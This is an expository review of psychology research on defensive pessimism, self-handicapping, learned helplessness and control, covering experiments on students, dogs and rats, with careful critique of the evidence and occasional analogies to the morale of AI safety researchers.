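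In an experiment in Norem and Cantor's *Defensive pessimism* (1986), some participants were told that they should expect to do well. Defensive pessimists who heard this performed worse than those left to approach the task in their own way, while encouragement did not hurt the optimists. Drawing on this research, Guth's *Defensive Pessimism and Goal Setting* (2018) attributes the worse performance to encouragement reminding defensive pessimists of their good record, which makes a low expectation harder to hold and leaves them anxious and unprepared for failure. Defensive pessimists who did badly after encouragement then denied having had control over the result, much as optimists do.

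Later attempts to repeat the finding have not confirmed it. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Encouragement on Defensive Pessimism as an Anxiety Amplifier*, Parra (2009) randomly assigned people high and low in defensive pessimism to receive encouragement or not, and gave them three sets of 15 anagrams. Encouragement did not disrupt the defensive pessimists' performance.

Guth's own experiment, also for a thesis, was larger but inconclusive. It had 256 usable participants, recruited online for 50 cents each, who thought of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a coat hanger. Some received a message that they should do very well, but it apparently had little effect on them. They rated the expectations placed on them at 4.60 out of 7, compared with 4.75 for the others. Guth concludes that encouragement hurt defensive pessimists who also had a difficult goal, but adding this combination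 to the main analysis explained only about 1% more of the variation in performance, which was not significant (p = 0.10). With so little at stake, participants may also not have been anxious enough to need the strategy.

Norem and Illingworth used a timed arithmetic task for the distraction experiment, published in 1993. According to Norem, defensive pessimists who were given a distracting task beforehand scored lower than those who thought through every outcome they could imagine. The distracted group also felt more anxious and less in control, and further analysis suggested that the anxiety explained their lower scores.

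A second study in the same paper followed people for several weeks as they pursued their own goals. Defensive pessimists reported more progress when the researchers prompted them to think through what they were doing. Working toward a goal for weeks is closer to a research career than doing a few minutes of arithmetic, but the study relied on participants' own reports of their progress. Someone who has just thought carefully about a goal may notice more progress, or feel that they ought to report some.

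In 1996, Spencer and Norem had each participant imagine either things going wrong, a flawless performance, or something relaxing, such as lying on a beach, before a game of darts. Defensive pessimists threw best after imagining things going wrong. This suggests their pessimism wasn't just a bad habit, since in that case imagining a flawless performance should have helped them most. Experiments of this type also found that optimists did worse when they had to dwell on possible mistakes, so the results don't support recommending negative imagery to everyone.

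In 1998 the psychologist Lawrence Sanna reported that defensive pessimists in a good mood spent less time imagining what might happen and then performed worse. Norem interprets this to mean that they treat bad feelings as a sign that they need to work harder. Gendolla and colleagues describe experiments on sadness and effort that are consistent with this interpretation.

Sanna's result warrants caution. He left the University of Michigan in 2012, several months after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, presented evidence of "odd statistical patterns", according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) counts eight retracted papers. It also finds that nine of Sanna's results from a different area of research, on how easily people can bring things to mind,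 were all unusually large for that field. None of this shows that anything is wrong with the 1998 data, but the experiment is weak evidence without independent support. Norem and Illingworth found in 2004 that defensive pessimists performed worst in a good mood and best in a bad one, which is some support, though it comes from the researcher who developed the theory.

Of these experiments, only the one on encouragement tried directly to change what defensive pessimists expected. The others changed what the pessimists thought about or how they felt. The evidence that they benefit from thinking through what could go wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence that they benefit from expecting to do badly. A researcher who became more hopeful about AI but kept looking for flaws in her own work might do just as well.

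### Whether imagining failure removes anxiety or puts it to use

Two main hypotheses try to explain why negative thinking would help. According to the *dissipation* hypothesis, a person who has imagined the worst finds the real task mild by comparison, so her anxiety fades and stops distracting her. According to the *harnessing* hypothesis, she stays anxious, or becomes more so, and the anxiety makes her more careful. Both predict better performance, so researchers cannot tell from scores alone which is right. In *The effects of negative reflection for defensive pessimists*, Seery, West and colleagues (2008) therefore measured how participants' bodies responded during the task.

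The researchers screened 677 students with a version of Norem and Cantor's questionnaire and excluded those who scored in the middle third. From the rest, they chose 27 defensive pessimists and 31 controls, all of whom said they had done well academically. The questions about optimism had proved unreliable, so the controls were people who didn't use defensive pessimism but weren't necessarily optimists.

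After a five-minute baseline recording, each participant heard the rules of what the experimenters called a test of reasoning ability. For the imagery exercise, participants then read four short scenarios and wrote about what each would be like. One group read about failing, such as freezing and having no answer to any question. Another read about succeeding, such as staying calm and answering everything, and the third read about relaxing with a favorite book.

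Participants had up to 15 seconds for each of the test's 12 items. Each item listed three words, and participants had to say a fourth that linked them, such as "ball" for *base*, *snow* and *dance*. People who find the right word usually know at once that it is right, so Seery and colleagues could treat wrong answers as guesses.

Seery and colleagues compared the last minute of the baseline with the first minute of the test. They used heart rate and the force of the heartbeat only to confirm that participants were trying. To tell how participants felt about the task, they looked at whether the arteries widened or narrowed and how much blood the heart pumped per minute. In a state called *challenge*, people judge that they can meet the demands of the task, their arteries widen, and the heart pumps more blood. In *threat*, the demands seem greater than the person's resources, the arteries tend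 to narrow, and the heart pumps the same amount of blood or less. The researchers combined the two changes into a single score that ran from threat to challenge.

Defensive pessimists who had used negative imagery showed more threat than those who had imagined relaxing, a large difference of 1.18 standard deviations. They were also less likely to guess, with 16.67% guessing at least once, against 80% after relaxing. The controls showed no significant difference on either measure. Both results favor the view that defensive pessimists harness their anxiety over the view that negative imagery dissipates it, which predicts less threat.

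However, the defensive pessimists did not clearly get more answers right. Seery and colleagues tested whether imagery affected the number of correct answers differently in defensive pessimists and controls, and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.15). It was also not significant for the number of items attempted (p = 0.10), but it was for the percentage of attempts that were correct. So negative imagery seems to have made defensive pessimists more cautious without clearly raising their scores. As Seery and colleagues acknowledge, caution helps on some tasks and not on others. It would help someone checking whether an AI system is safe to release, but it could hold back someone who needs to try many ideas that will probably fail.

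The defensive pessimists who imagined success did not differ significantly in accuracy from either of the other groups. This result does not support the dart experiment's finding that imagining a flawless performance is worse for defensive pessimists than imagining mistakes.

The groups were also tiny. The reported effect sizes are consistent with six defensive pessimists in the negative group and ten in the relaxation group, which would mean that one of the six guessed, compared with eight of the ten. With so few people, only a difference larger than about one standard deviation would be statistically significant, so a significant difference probably overstates the true effect. Seery and colleagues also report that threat partly accounted for the effect of imagery on guessing, but they note that this analysis cannot establish cause and effect. It would also have relied on the same 16 people.

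The earlier distraction experiment fits less well with harnessing, because defensive pessimists who had thought through the outcomes felt less anxious than those who had not. The methods might explain the difference, since participants in the distraction experiment considered every outcome they could think of and then described their feelings, while those in the other experiment wrote only about failures and had their circulation measured. Working through a full range of outcomes might calm people in a way that picturing disaster doesn't, but neither experiment tested that. Ramírez-Maestre and colleagues wrote in 2020 that more research was still needed to choose between the two hypotheses.

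### How well the laboratory results carry over

These experiments mostly didn't let participants act on the problems they imagined, a step that seems essential in Sarah's case. Seery and colleagues gave participants no chance to study or practice, and they point out that the arithmetic and dart experiments didn't either. This deliberately separated the immediate effect of negative thinking from the effect of better preparation. The experiments may therefore understate how much the strategy helps when people have weeks to prepare. Alternatively, the benefit in daily life may come almost entirely from the preparation, in which case anyone with a good checklist could get it without the pessimism.

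The tasks were also short and compulsory, so they do not show whether defensive pessimists volunteer for difficult work or stay with it for years. They measured how well people performed but did not directly measure how hard they worked.

Comparing only the most pessimistic students with the most optimistic also makes the difference look larger than it is among people in general, and leaves out the many who fall between them. Participants were not randomly assigned to be defensive pessimists or strategic optimists. Defensive pessimists tend to have lower self-esteem, so differences between the groups could come from traits such as self-esteem rather than from the strategy. Comparisons within a group are safer, because defensive pessimists were randomly assigned to imagine either failing or relaxing.

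Independent evidence is also scarce. Norem took part in the experiments on encouragement, distraction and darts, and in the 2004 study of mood. Sanna's work has the problems already described. The remaining evidence comes from Seery and colleagues, who found more caution but no clear gain in scores, and from the two theses on encouragement. Some recent replications did not test performance. For example, Shimizu, Koike and colleagues repeated a study in the United Kingdom on how people intend to treat strangers (*Effects of cognitive strategies on behavioral intentions towards strangers*, 2020).

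Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive. Seery and colleagues mention a 2002 study in which college athletes who were defensive pessimists performed well in track and field despite being more anxious than others. A study from Singapore is closer to AI safety because it concerned a public danger rather than a test of skill. During an outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, defensive pessimists worried more than strategic optimists but, according to Norem, also took more of the precautions recommended by health authorities. The study cannot show that the strategy caused the extra precautions, since anxious people might have taken them anyway. People worried about SARS also had official instructions to follow, which people worried about superintelligence do not have.

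## When defensive pessimism stops helping

The defensive pessimists in these experiments expected to do worse than their past results suggested, but did about as well as the optimists. Researchers built this pattern into the studies by counting people as defensive pessimists only if they reported having done well before. The findings therefore describe people who expect failure but usually succeed, and are much weaker evidence about people who expect failure because they have often failed.

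### Expecting failure for good reason

Suppose two students, Maria and Tom, both expect 55% on their next exam. Maria has averaged 80% so far, and Tom has averaged 55%. If Maria also thinks through what could go wrong and prepares for it, she is using defensive pessimism. Tom is a *realistic pessimist*, because his low expectation matches his poor past results.

A questionnaire that asked only about expectations could not distinguish Maria from Tom, so researchers also ask about the past. Norem and Cantor asked students which of four self-descriptions fitted them best. Each description paired a good or bad past with high or low expectations, and Norem and Cantor regarded a bad past with low expectations as similar to depression. In a later version of the questionnaire, people rate their past success from 1 to 7. Zimmerman and LaDuke used this version to study law students in *Every Silver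 Lining Has a Cloud* (2017), and excluded everyone who rated their past success 4 or lower.

Without a rule like this, researchers would mix people who use a strategy with people who are simply reporting their past results. But the rule means that these studies can't show what happens when Tom thinks through everything that could go wrong. He might benefit as much as Maria does, or he might list things that have already happened to him and that he couldn't prevent last time either.

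Norem and Cantor suspected that the strategy would stop working for someone like Tom. After a string of failures, they wrote, low expectations become "merely realistic" and no longer soften the next failure. The person may become convinced that taking control is impossible and stop acting, much as people with depression do. They also thought a long run of successes could weaken the strategy, because a person who always does well may no longer be able to believe she will fail, so fear stops motivating her to prepare.

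Their experiment tested neither of these suggestions for later research. It did show how defensive pessimists responded to a single failure. Those who were falsely told they had done badly on their first anagrams lowered their predictions from about 6.5 to 4.6 on the 11-point scale, but their scores on the next set were not significantly worse than anyone else's. However, one disappointing score on a word puzzle is very different from years of failure.

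A person's record also depends on the task. An AI safety researcher may have a good record of designing experiments, but nobody has a record of preventing human extinction by AI.

### What happens over several years

Nancy Cantor and Julie Norem followed college students in a study published in 1989. By the third year, the defensive pessimists had slightly lower grades than the optimists. They also reported significantly more stress, more psychological symptoms and less satisfaction with their lives. At the time, Cantor and Norem thought the strategy might do harm that builds up.

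Norem later became less sure. The study hadn't controlled for how stressed the students were, or how well they were doing, at the beginning, so it hadn't directly tested whether the defensive pessimists had got worse. If they were already more stressed when they arrived, their grades would look fairly impressive.

But according to Zimmerman and LaDuke's account of the same study, the two groups did not differ in grades, perceived stress or life satisfaction in the first and second years. This makes it less likely that the third-year gap was there all along, but doesn't rule it out, since a gap can be too small to reach significance one year and just large enough the next. Defensive pessimism may do harm that builds up over time, but the study did not establish this.

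In 2007 Norem and Jasmina Burdzovic Andreas published a better-designed study that followed students from their first year of college until a year after graduation. They measured self-esteem several times and estimated how each person's changed. They also added a third group of students, who were as anxious as the defensive pessimists but did not use the strategy.

| Group | Anxiety | Self-esteem at the start | Self-esteem over time |
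|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic optimists | Lower | High | Hardly changed |
| Defensive pessimists | High | Low | Rose almost to the optimists' level |
| Other anxious students | High | Low | Fell |

The defensive pessimists also finished ahead of the other anxious students on virtually every other outcome the study measured.

Whether defensive pessimism looks harmful or helpful therefore depends on whom defensive pessimists are compared with. They seem to suffer more stress than optimists without gaining anything from it, but they seem to do well compared with other anxious people. The second comparison is more useful to someone deciding how to handle her own anxiety, because she can't choose never to have been anxious.

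The students chose their own strategies, however, so something else may have caused the difference. The anxious students who didn't use defensive pessimism may have had worse records or been closer to depression from the start, and either could explain both why they didn't use it and why their self-esteem fell. Self-esteem is also not a measure of effort.

A large study of African American students did measure persistence. According to Norem, it found that at mostly white universities, those who used defensive pessimism stayed enrolled at about the same rate as white students, while African American students who didn't use it were significantly more likely to leave. This is some of the best evidence that the strategy is associated with persistence over years, though these students weren't randomly assigned to it either.

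None of these comparisons includes people like Tom. To find out whether the strategy helps realistic pessimists, researchers would have to compare people who use it with people who don't but have equally poor records, and the usual screening excludes both groups.

In other long-term work, researchers have studied the strategy's two parts, low expectations and thinking through what might happen, separately. Zimmerman and LaDuke report that the psychologists Andrew Martin, Herbert Marsh and Raymond Debus found more benefit in the thinking than in low expectations, which did not necessarily help. In an earlier study of first-year college students, defensive pessimists who did more of this thinking got higher grades, while optimists who did more of it tended to get lower ones. Both results fit the laboratory evidence, which is also stronger for thinking things through than for expecting to do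 badly. If these findings are right, a realistic pessimist might get most of the benefit by planning for problems, whatever he expects.

### Making an excuse in advance

Self-handicapping can do more than supply an excuse. In Norem's example, a socially anxious person who drinks too much at a party can blame the alcohol if he embarrasses himself, but he also drinks to calm down. Norem and Cantor point out that a student who hardly studies and passes anyway seems exceptionally able. Hardly studying protects her self-esteem whether she passes or fails, but it makes failing more likely.

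Several studies have compared defensive pessimists with self-handicappers, and according to Norem, the defensive pessimists typically perform significantly better. In a study of seventh graders, defensive pessimists managed distractions better than self-handicappers and were more confident that they could remain good students. Norem and Cantor suspected that people turn to self-handicapping when their fear of failure is especially intense, but they had no evidence for this.

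Defensive pessimism and self-handicapping may be harder to separate in practice. Some students might use both, and a recent preprint links defensive pessimism to procrastination, which can be a form of self-handicapping. *Defensive pessimism influences approaches to learning psychological well-being and academic performance* covers 628 undergraduates at the University of Ioannina in Greece. Students who scored higher on defensive pessimism procrastinated more, and those who procrastinated more had lower grades, lower well-being and less organized study habits. Defensive pessimism had no direct link to any of these outcomes, so any harm came through procrastination.

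This finding calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers built their measure of defensive pessimism from a questionnaire about psychological defenses, so it may have picked up pessimistic students who don't plan. And although the title uses the word "influences", the evidence is a statistical model of students' own reports. The procrastination could have come first, because students who put off their work have good reason to expect a bad result.

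### Stress and motivation among students

Zimmerman and LaDuke's study started from an earlier finding that optimistic law students got worse grades than other law students. The earlier team, which included Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, suggested that the successful pessimists might be defensive pessimists. This seemed plausible because law students spend much of their time reading about things that went wrong.

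Zimmerman and LaDuke found no relationship between defensive pessimism and grades among 76 law students, but students who used the strategy more reported more stress. They point out that good grades can therefore hide distress, so a law school that looks only at grades will miss some students who need help.

Govind and Pereira (2026), in *Defensive Pessimism and Academic Stress among College Students*, found a similar link among 106 postgraduates in India. The correlation was 0.29, so defensive pessimism accounted for 8.5% of the variation in stress. The strategy might cause stress, since imagining disasters is unpleasant. Stressed students might also be more likely to adopt it, or an anxious temperament might cause both. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three would produce the same correlation.

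Another problem for studies of motivation is finding enough defensive pessimists. Gibbons (2022), in *Understanding the role of stress, personality and coping on learning motivation*, surveyed 162 psychology students in the United Kingdom during the pandemic. Gibbons classed students as defensive pessimists if they scored in the top quarter for each of defensive pessimism, anxiety and satisfaction with their course. Only 11 did. These students were about as motivated to learn as the 44 most optimistic students (7.6 against 7.2), but much less happy (10.6 against 16.9) and less satisfied with life.

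Gibbons concluded that the strategy was as effective as optimism in motivating anxious students. But a study of 11 people can easily miss a real difference. The way the students were selected is a bigger problem. Gibbons tried to exclude realistic pessimists by using course satisfaction as a sign that students had been doing well. But students who say they enjoy their studies will probably also say they find the course motivating, whatever strategy they use. Gibbons acknowledges that satisfaction depends on the teaching as well as on past results, and suggests using grades too.

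### Starting again after a real failure

Entrepreneurs whose companies have failed are closer to realistic pessimists than successful students are. In *How Do Failed Entrepreneurs Cope with Their Prior Failure*, Hwang and Choi (2021) surveyed 277 of them in South Korea. All had closed a business within the previous three years, and about a third had failed more than once. Those who used defensive pessimism more tended to have a stronger intention to start another company (a correlation of 0.25), but the correlation with optimism was higher (0.35).

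This suggests that people can still combine defensive pessimism with plans to try again after a serious failure. But Hwang and Choi recruited participants from courses for people already preparing to start another business, so they would have missed anyone who had failed, expected to fail again and taken an ordinary job. The study therefore can't show whether defensive pessimism makes people more likely to try again, only that it is associated with somewhat firmer plans among those already trying. It also measured only participants' intentions and did not follow them to see who started a company or how it did.

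The questionnaire may also not have captured the whole strategy, because Hwang and Choi kept only a few of its questions to save participants time. According to the theory, people use defensive pessimism because they are afraid of failing, but in this sample its correlation with fear of failure was almost zero (0.01). Hwang and Choi's statistical model did find a small positive link between the two.

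### What the strategy seems to need

This research suggests that defensive pessimism works best for someone who has usually succeeded at similar tasks, can identify what could go wrong and do something about it, and is working on a task with a definite end. These conditions are inferred from who took part in the studies and what they were doing. None of the studies removed the conditions one at a time to test whether the strategy still worked.

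The need for a record of success is the least certain, because researchers excluded the people whose results could have tested it. It is still plausible, since Maria has prepared for exams before and done well, which gives her reason to think preparation works, while Tom may have prepared just as carefully and failed.

People who use defensive pessimism prepare for what might go wrong, as Sarah did before her trip, so the strategy requires dangers that they can name and act on. Zimmerman and LaDuke cite the psychologists Kate Sweeny and Angelica Falkenstein, who argue that defensive pessimism is most useful before a performance, while people still have direct control over the result.

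Defensive pessimism seems to suit tasks that have an end, judging by what happens afterward. In a study by Carolin Showers and Cherie Ruben, defensive pessimists were more anxious than optimists before a stressful event in their lives. Once it was over, their anxiety fell to the optimists' level and they thought about the event less, unlike people with depression. Sweeny and Sara Andrews studied a longer wait, among law graduates who had taken the California bar exam and were waiting for their results. Those who scored higher on defensive pessimism were more anxious and ruminated more during the wait. They could no longer change their answers, so the cause may have been the lack of control as much as the waiting. It may also be that anxious people are more likely to use the strategy.

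## Learned helplessness: the effect of having no control

The law graduates waiting for their bar results could have been distressed by the chance of failing or by having no way left to change the result. Separating these two causes requires an experiment in which some subjects can control a bad event and others go through the same event without control. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier ran one on dogs in the 1960s, as graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania.

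### Three groups of dogs

Two older students in Seligman and Maier's laboratory had noticed by accident that dogs given unavoidable electric shocks later failed to escape shock in a different place, where escape was easy. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) asked whether the cause was the shock itself or the lack of control over it.

They divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. On the first day, dogs in the *escape* group hung in a hammock and received 64 shocks, each of which they could stop by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the *yoked* group also received 64 shocks, each as long as the escape group's average for that shock, but pressing the panel did nothing. Most of them stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks.

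The next day, each dog went into a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could end the shock by jumping over the barrier, or avoid it by jumping before it started. Each dog had ten trials.

| Group | First day | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
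| Escape | Shocks they could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | Matching shocks they could not stop | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | Nothing | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The escape group received as much shock as the yoked group but later did about as well as the dogs that had received none. The shocks alone therefore can't explain the result, whether by exhausting the dogs or by getting them used to pain. The two shocked groups differed only in whether pressing the panel stopped the shock, so lack of control must have made the difference.

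The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier had dropped two dogs from the escape group because they never learned to press the panel, which could have removed slow learners from that group. But one of the two later escaped normally from the box, and the other was too ill to test. Later experiments produced the same effect, though never in every dog. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reports that of about 150 dogs given inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969, two thirds became helpless, one third behaved normally, and none fell in between. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' lives before the laboratory explained the difference.

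Helpless dogs were physically able to jump. When a researcher opened a door on the far side at the end of a session, a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often jump the barrier to get out.

A second experiment showed how to prevent helplessness. Dogs that learned to escape in the box before receiving inescapable shock in the hammock could still escape afterward, an effect the researchers called immunization. Having had control also made these dogs more persistent in the hammock, where they pressed the useless panel more than dogs without that experience did. Seligman, Maier and Geer later cured helpless dogs by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that ended the shock (*Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, 1968).

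### What counts as control

Maier and Seligman define control by comparing two probabilities. An animal controls an outcome if some action changes how likely it is:

probability of the outcome if the animal acts ≠ probability of the outcome if it does not

An animal has no control over an outcome if the outcome is equally likely whatever the animal does. Suppose a rat gets food half the times it presses a lever and a fifth of the times it doesn't. The rat has control, even though half its presses fail. If it instead gets food half the time whatever it does, food follows a press as often as before, but the rat has no control.

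Having low odds of success is different from having no control. A person's marginal effect is the difference between the probability of success if they act and the probability if they don't. Learned helplessness theory is about people who believe this difference is zero.

According to the original theory, the yoked dogs learned in the hammock that nothing they did affected the shock, and they expected the same in the box. This expectation made them less motivated to try. It also made it harder for them to learn from success. A yoked dog would sometimes jump the barrier, end the shock, and then go back to sitting passively on the next trial. Maier and Seligman list emotional disturbance as a third effect.

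If people are like dogs in this respect, a despairing researcher might run fewer experiments and dismiss a good result as a fluke.

### From dogs to students

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, looked for the same pattern in 96 students. They ran four experiments, each with three groups of eight. In two, students first heard a loud tone 45 times. One group could stop it by pressing a button four times, another heard the same tones but had a button that did nothing, and the third just listened. The other two experiments used puzzles instead. To make the puzzles unsolvable, the experimenter called answers right or wrong according to a fixed list, whatever the student said. All the students then did a task they could control, either stopping a noise by sliding a knob or solving 20 anagrams.

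In three of the four experiments, students who had lacked control did worse on the second task than the other groups, though not on every measure. Students who had been unable to stop the tone were worse at anagrams, so the effect carried over between different kinds of task. The fourth experiment, with puzzles followed by anagrams, showed no significant effect. Hiroto and Seligman repeated it with four unsolvable puzzles instead of three, and the effect appeared.

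The results are weaker evidence about effort than about performance. Students in the different groups reported trying about equally hard. Those who had no control might have tried less without noticing, or tried just as hard but thought less clearly. They also knew that both tasks belonged to one experiment, so failing at the first could have made them suspect a trick in the second. Hiroto and Seligman acknowledge that nobody knew whether the helplessness would persist outside the laboratory.

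An earlier experiment suggests that people don't need to experience failure to become passive. Hiroto (1974) found that telling participants their results depended on chance made them worse at escaping a noise, much as earlier exposure to uncontrollable noise did. This is closer to the situation of an AI safety researcher, who has never lived through an AI catastrophe and can only have come to believe one is uncontrollable by reading, listening or thinking.

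### How people explain their lack of control

A student who couldn't stop the tone might conclude that nobody could stop it, or that others could but she was too slow to work out how. Students in Hiroto and Seligman's experiments tended to agree with both explanations, and the original theory did not distinguish between them.

In *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) revised the theory of learned helplessness. They describe a father who does everything he can for a child with leukemia and finally accepts that neither he nor anyone else can cure the child, which they call *universal* helplessness. They also describe a student who studies endlessly, hires tutors, fails anyway and decides he is stupid. His helplessness is *personal* because he thinks his classmates could pass. It resembles low self-efficacy, because he doubts his own ability to do what passing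 requires. Both the father and the student stop trying, but they predict that only the student will lose self-esteem.

In the revised theory, people who find that they have no control ask why, and their answer affects how long the helplessness lasts and how far it spreads. They may see the cause as *internal* (in themselves) or *external*, as *stable* (it will still be there next time) or *unstable* (it may not be), and as *global* (it affects many parts of life) or *specific* (it affects only the task at hand). The table shows how a student might explain a bad result on the mathematics part of an entrance exam.

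| Type of cause | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and global | "I'm not intelligent" | "I was exhausted" |
| Internal and specific | "I'm bad at mathematics" | "I was fed up with mathematics problems" |
| External and global | "The company sets unfair tests" | "It was an unlucky day" |
| External and specific | "The company sets unfair mathematics tests" | "I was unlucky on that mathematics test" |

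A student who fails a mathematics exam and blames low intelligence would be expected to do badly on a verbal test an hour later and again when she retakes the exam. If she thinks she is bad only at mathematics, she should recover for the verbal test. If she blames exhaustion, she should do badly on the verbal test but not on the retake. A person's usual way of explaining bad events is their *explanatory style*.

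The belief that one has no control can be true. Abramson and colleagues count the father in their example as helpless even though he is right that the disease is incurable. So showing that a pessimist in AI safety is helpless in this sense would not show that her beliefs are wrong. The revised theory also treats the belief as a matter of degree. It predicts that people try less the more certain they are that they have no control, so someone who is 60% sure that nothing can be done should still make some effort.

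In 1989 Abramson and two other colleagues revised the theory again to explain one kind of depression, and called the new version hopelessness theory. *Hopelessness* means expecting that something very bad will happen, or that something badly wanted won't, and believing that one can do nothing about it. Explanatory style became less important, because people can also become hopeless by inferring that an event will have terrible consequences or that it proves something bad about them. According to the theory, interpreting events pessimistically makes people vulnerable to depression, but leads to it mainly when something bad happens.

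By this definition, a high p(doom) meets only one of the two conditions for hopelessness. A researcher who expects a catastrophe but thinks her work could help prevent it is pessimistic without being hopeless.

Both revisions steered research toward depression and away from effort. *Explanatory style and helplessness* points out that most studies of explanatory style had not measured helpless behavior. It reports that among 40 students, those who explained bad events by stable and global causes were less likely to take steps to improve matters. This supports the theory, but the sample is small, and the students' past experiences could have shaped both their explanations and their behavior. *Predicting when uncontrollability will produce performance deficits* goes further, arguing that performance falls under different conditions from those the 1978 theory predicts.

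### Teaching children to blame effort

If explanations cause helplessness, changing them should reduce it. Carol Dweck tested this in 1975 with 12 children aged 8 to 13 who coped very badly with failure at schoolwork. Half of them practiced on arithmetic problems that they could nearly always solve. The other half also failed some problems, and each time the experimenter told them that they should have tried harder. Afterward, the first group still did much worse following a failure, while the children who had learned to blame a lack of effort kept up their performance or improved it.

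Lack of effort is a useful explanation because a child can change it before the next problem. Dweck's result also suggests that success alone doesn't protect people against failure. But the study had only 12 children, and blaming lack of effort suits arithmetic because trying harder usually helps. A researcher whose project failed because her method didn't suit the problem would learn the wrong lesson from being told to work harder, and might exhaust herself. Blaming the method would be more accurate and would still leave her something to change.

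### Trying harder before giving up

Most dogs in the yoked group stopped pressing the panel after about 30 shocks. Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed in 1975 that people respond to losing control in two stages. People who expected to have control first become angry and try harder to regain it, which Brehm called *reactance*. If nothing works, they gradually conclude that they have no control and become passive. Wortman and Brehm thought that people who never expected control would skip the first stage, and that both responses would be stronger when the outcome mattered more.

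Some experiments fit this account. *Effects of noncontingent reinforcement on tasks of differing importance* (1975) reports that among 63 undergraduates, having no control sometimes improved later performance and sometimes harmed it. Harm was more likely after more experience without control and when the students thought the task was important. *The conceptualization of helplessness* reports that after only one unsolvable problem, students described anger and attempts to cope. *Reactance and Helplessness Following Exposure to Unsolvable Problems* (1988) reports that after four such problems, students who tended to blame themselves felt more incompetent and performed worse than those who blamed outside causes. Hiroto and Seligman found no helplessness after three puzzles but did find it after four, which also fits the idea that people need enough failure before they give up. However, each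 group had only eight students, so the difference could have been chance.

Thoits's *Patterns of Coping with Controllable and Uncontrollable Events* describes a long debate, with inconsistent experimental results, over whether uncontrollable stress makes people give up or try harder. The two-stage theory could explain the inconsistency, since different experiments might have tested people at different stages. But unless researchers can predict when people move from one stage to the other, they can make the theory fit almost any result.

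For AI safety, the theory suggests that someone who has just become alarmed might work very hard for a while and then become discouraged, so a survey of newcomers would be misleading about the long-term effects of alarm. It also suggests that high stakes could eventually make passivity worse. Both predictions are large extrapolations, from a few puzzles in one session to years of work.

### How well the human findings have held up

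Uncontrollable events can impair people's later performance, but researchers disagree about whether this happens because people learn that trying is useless. *Learned helplessness and egotism* examines a competing explanation, the *egotism hypothesis*, which holds that people who have just failed try less to protect their self-esteem, a behavior called self-handicapping.

The two explanations predict different results when an experimenter describes the next task as very difficult. People who have learned that effort is useless should do no better, while people who are protecting their self-esteem should do better, because they can try and still blame any failure on the task. In 1978 Arthur Frankel and Melvin Snyder found that students who had worked on unsolvable problems did better when they believed the next task was very hard. Some apparent helplessness in the laboratory may therefore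 have been face-saving. That explanation works less well for someone who has concluded that nobody can prevent a catastrophe, because her failure wouldn't reflect badly on her in particular.

*The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* reports a newer experiment that included brain scans. People made fewer attempts to avoid an unpleasant tone after repeatedly hearing it with no control over it. When they gained control in a new setting, they became active again, and those whose behavior changed most showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. During the phase without control, however, their behavior did not differ significantly between the unpleasant tone and a neutral one, so boredom may explain some of the decline.

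Evidence from daily life is weaker. In Riddell and colleagues' review, feeling powerless predicted giving up less clearly than one would expect if learned helplessness were a major reason why people abandon their goals, although the estimate was imprecise. People outside the laboratory can also ask for help, change methods or leave, which the yoked dogs could not do.

### The reversal: control is what animals learn

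The animal findings have held up better, but Maier and Seligman reversed their original explanation of them in 2016. They argued that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and that animals that learn they have control don't become passive.

The results of the three-group experiment fit both theories. Under the original theory, the yoked dogs learned that they could not control the shocks, while the escape dogs learned nothing that affected their later behavior. Under the new theory, 64 shocks would have made any dog passive, but the escape dogs stayed active because they learned that pressing the panel stopped the shocks.

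*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes two problems with the original theory. In most experiments, helplessness disappeared after two or three days, which is odd if the animal has learned something about the world. (Five of the six helpless dogs in 1967 still failed a week later, but they had also spent the second day failing in the box.) Inescapable shock also affected sleep, appetite and social behavior, which a theory about expectations did not easily explain.

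The new explanation came from experiments on rats, each placed in a small box with a wheel. One group receives tail shocks that it can end by turning the wheel, a yoked group receives identical shocks but cannot control them, and a third group receives none. The shocks activate the *dorsal raphe nucleus*, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that releases the chemical messenger serotonin. The serotonin reaches areas that increase fear and suppress escape. After inescapable shock, the cluster remains oversensitive for a few days, which explains why the passivity is temporary.

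When a rat can stop the shocks by turning the wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this control and sends signals that quiet the brainstem cluster. When researchers switched off this prefrontal area in rats that had control, the rats learned to turn the wheel just as quickly but later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated the area in rats without control, those rats later escaped normally. The protection therefore came from activity in this circuit, which having control normally triggers.

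Control also had lasting effects. Young rats that had learned to stop shocks were still protected against the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later. In another experiment, rats with earlier experience of control pushed harder in a contest for a warm spot on a cold floor than rats that had never been shocked. Baratta and colleagues suggest that control makes animals respond more actively to later difficulties in general, rather than just offsetting the harm done by stress.

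The 2023 paper reports that control protected rats from later passivity only when they learned to turn the wheel in a *goal-directed* way, with the brain tracking whether the action causes the result. Rats that learned by *habit*, turning the wheel whenever a shock came, were not protected. Nearly all the earlier work had used males, and when researchers tested females, control gave them no protection. The females turned the wheel just as well but relied mainly on habit. When researchers blocked the habit system, or blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal area, control protected the females too.

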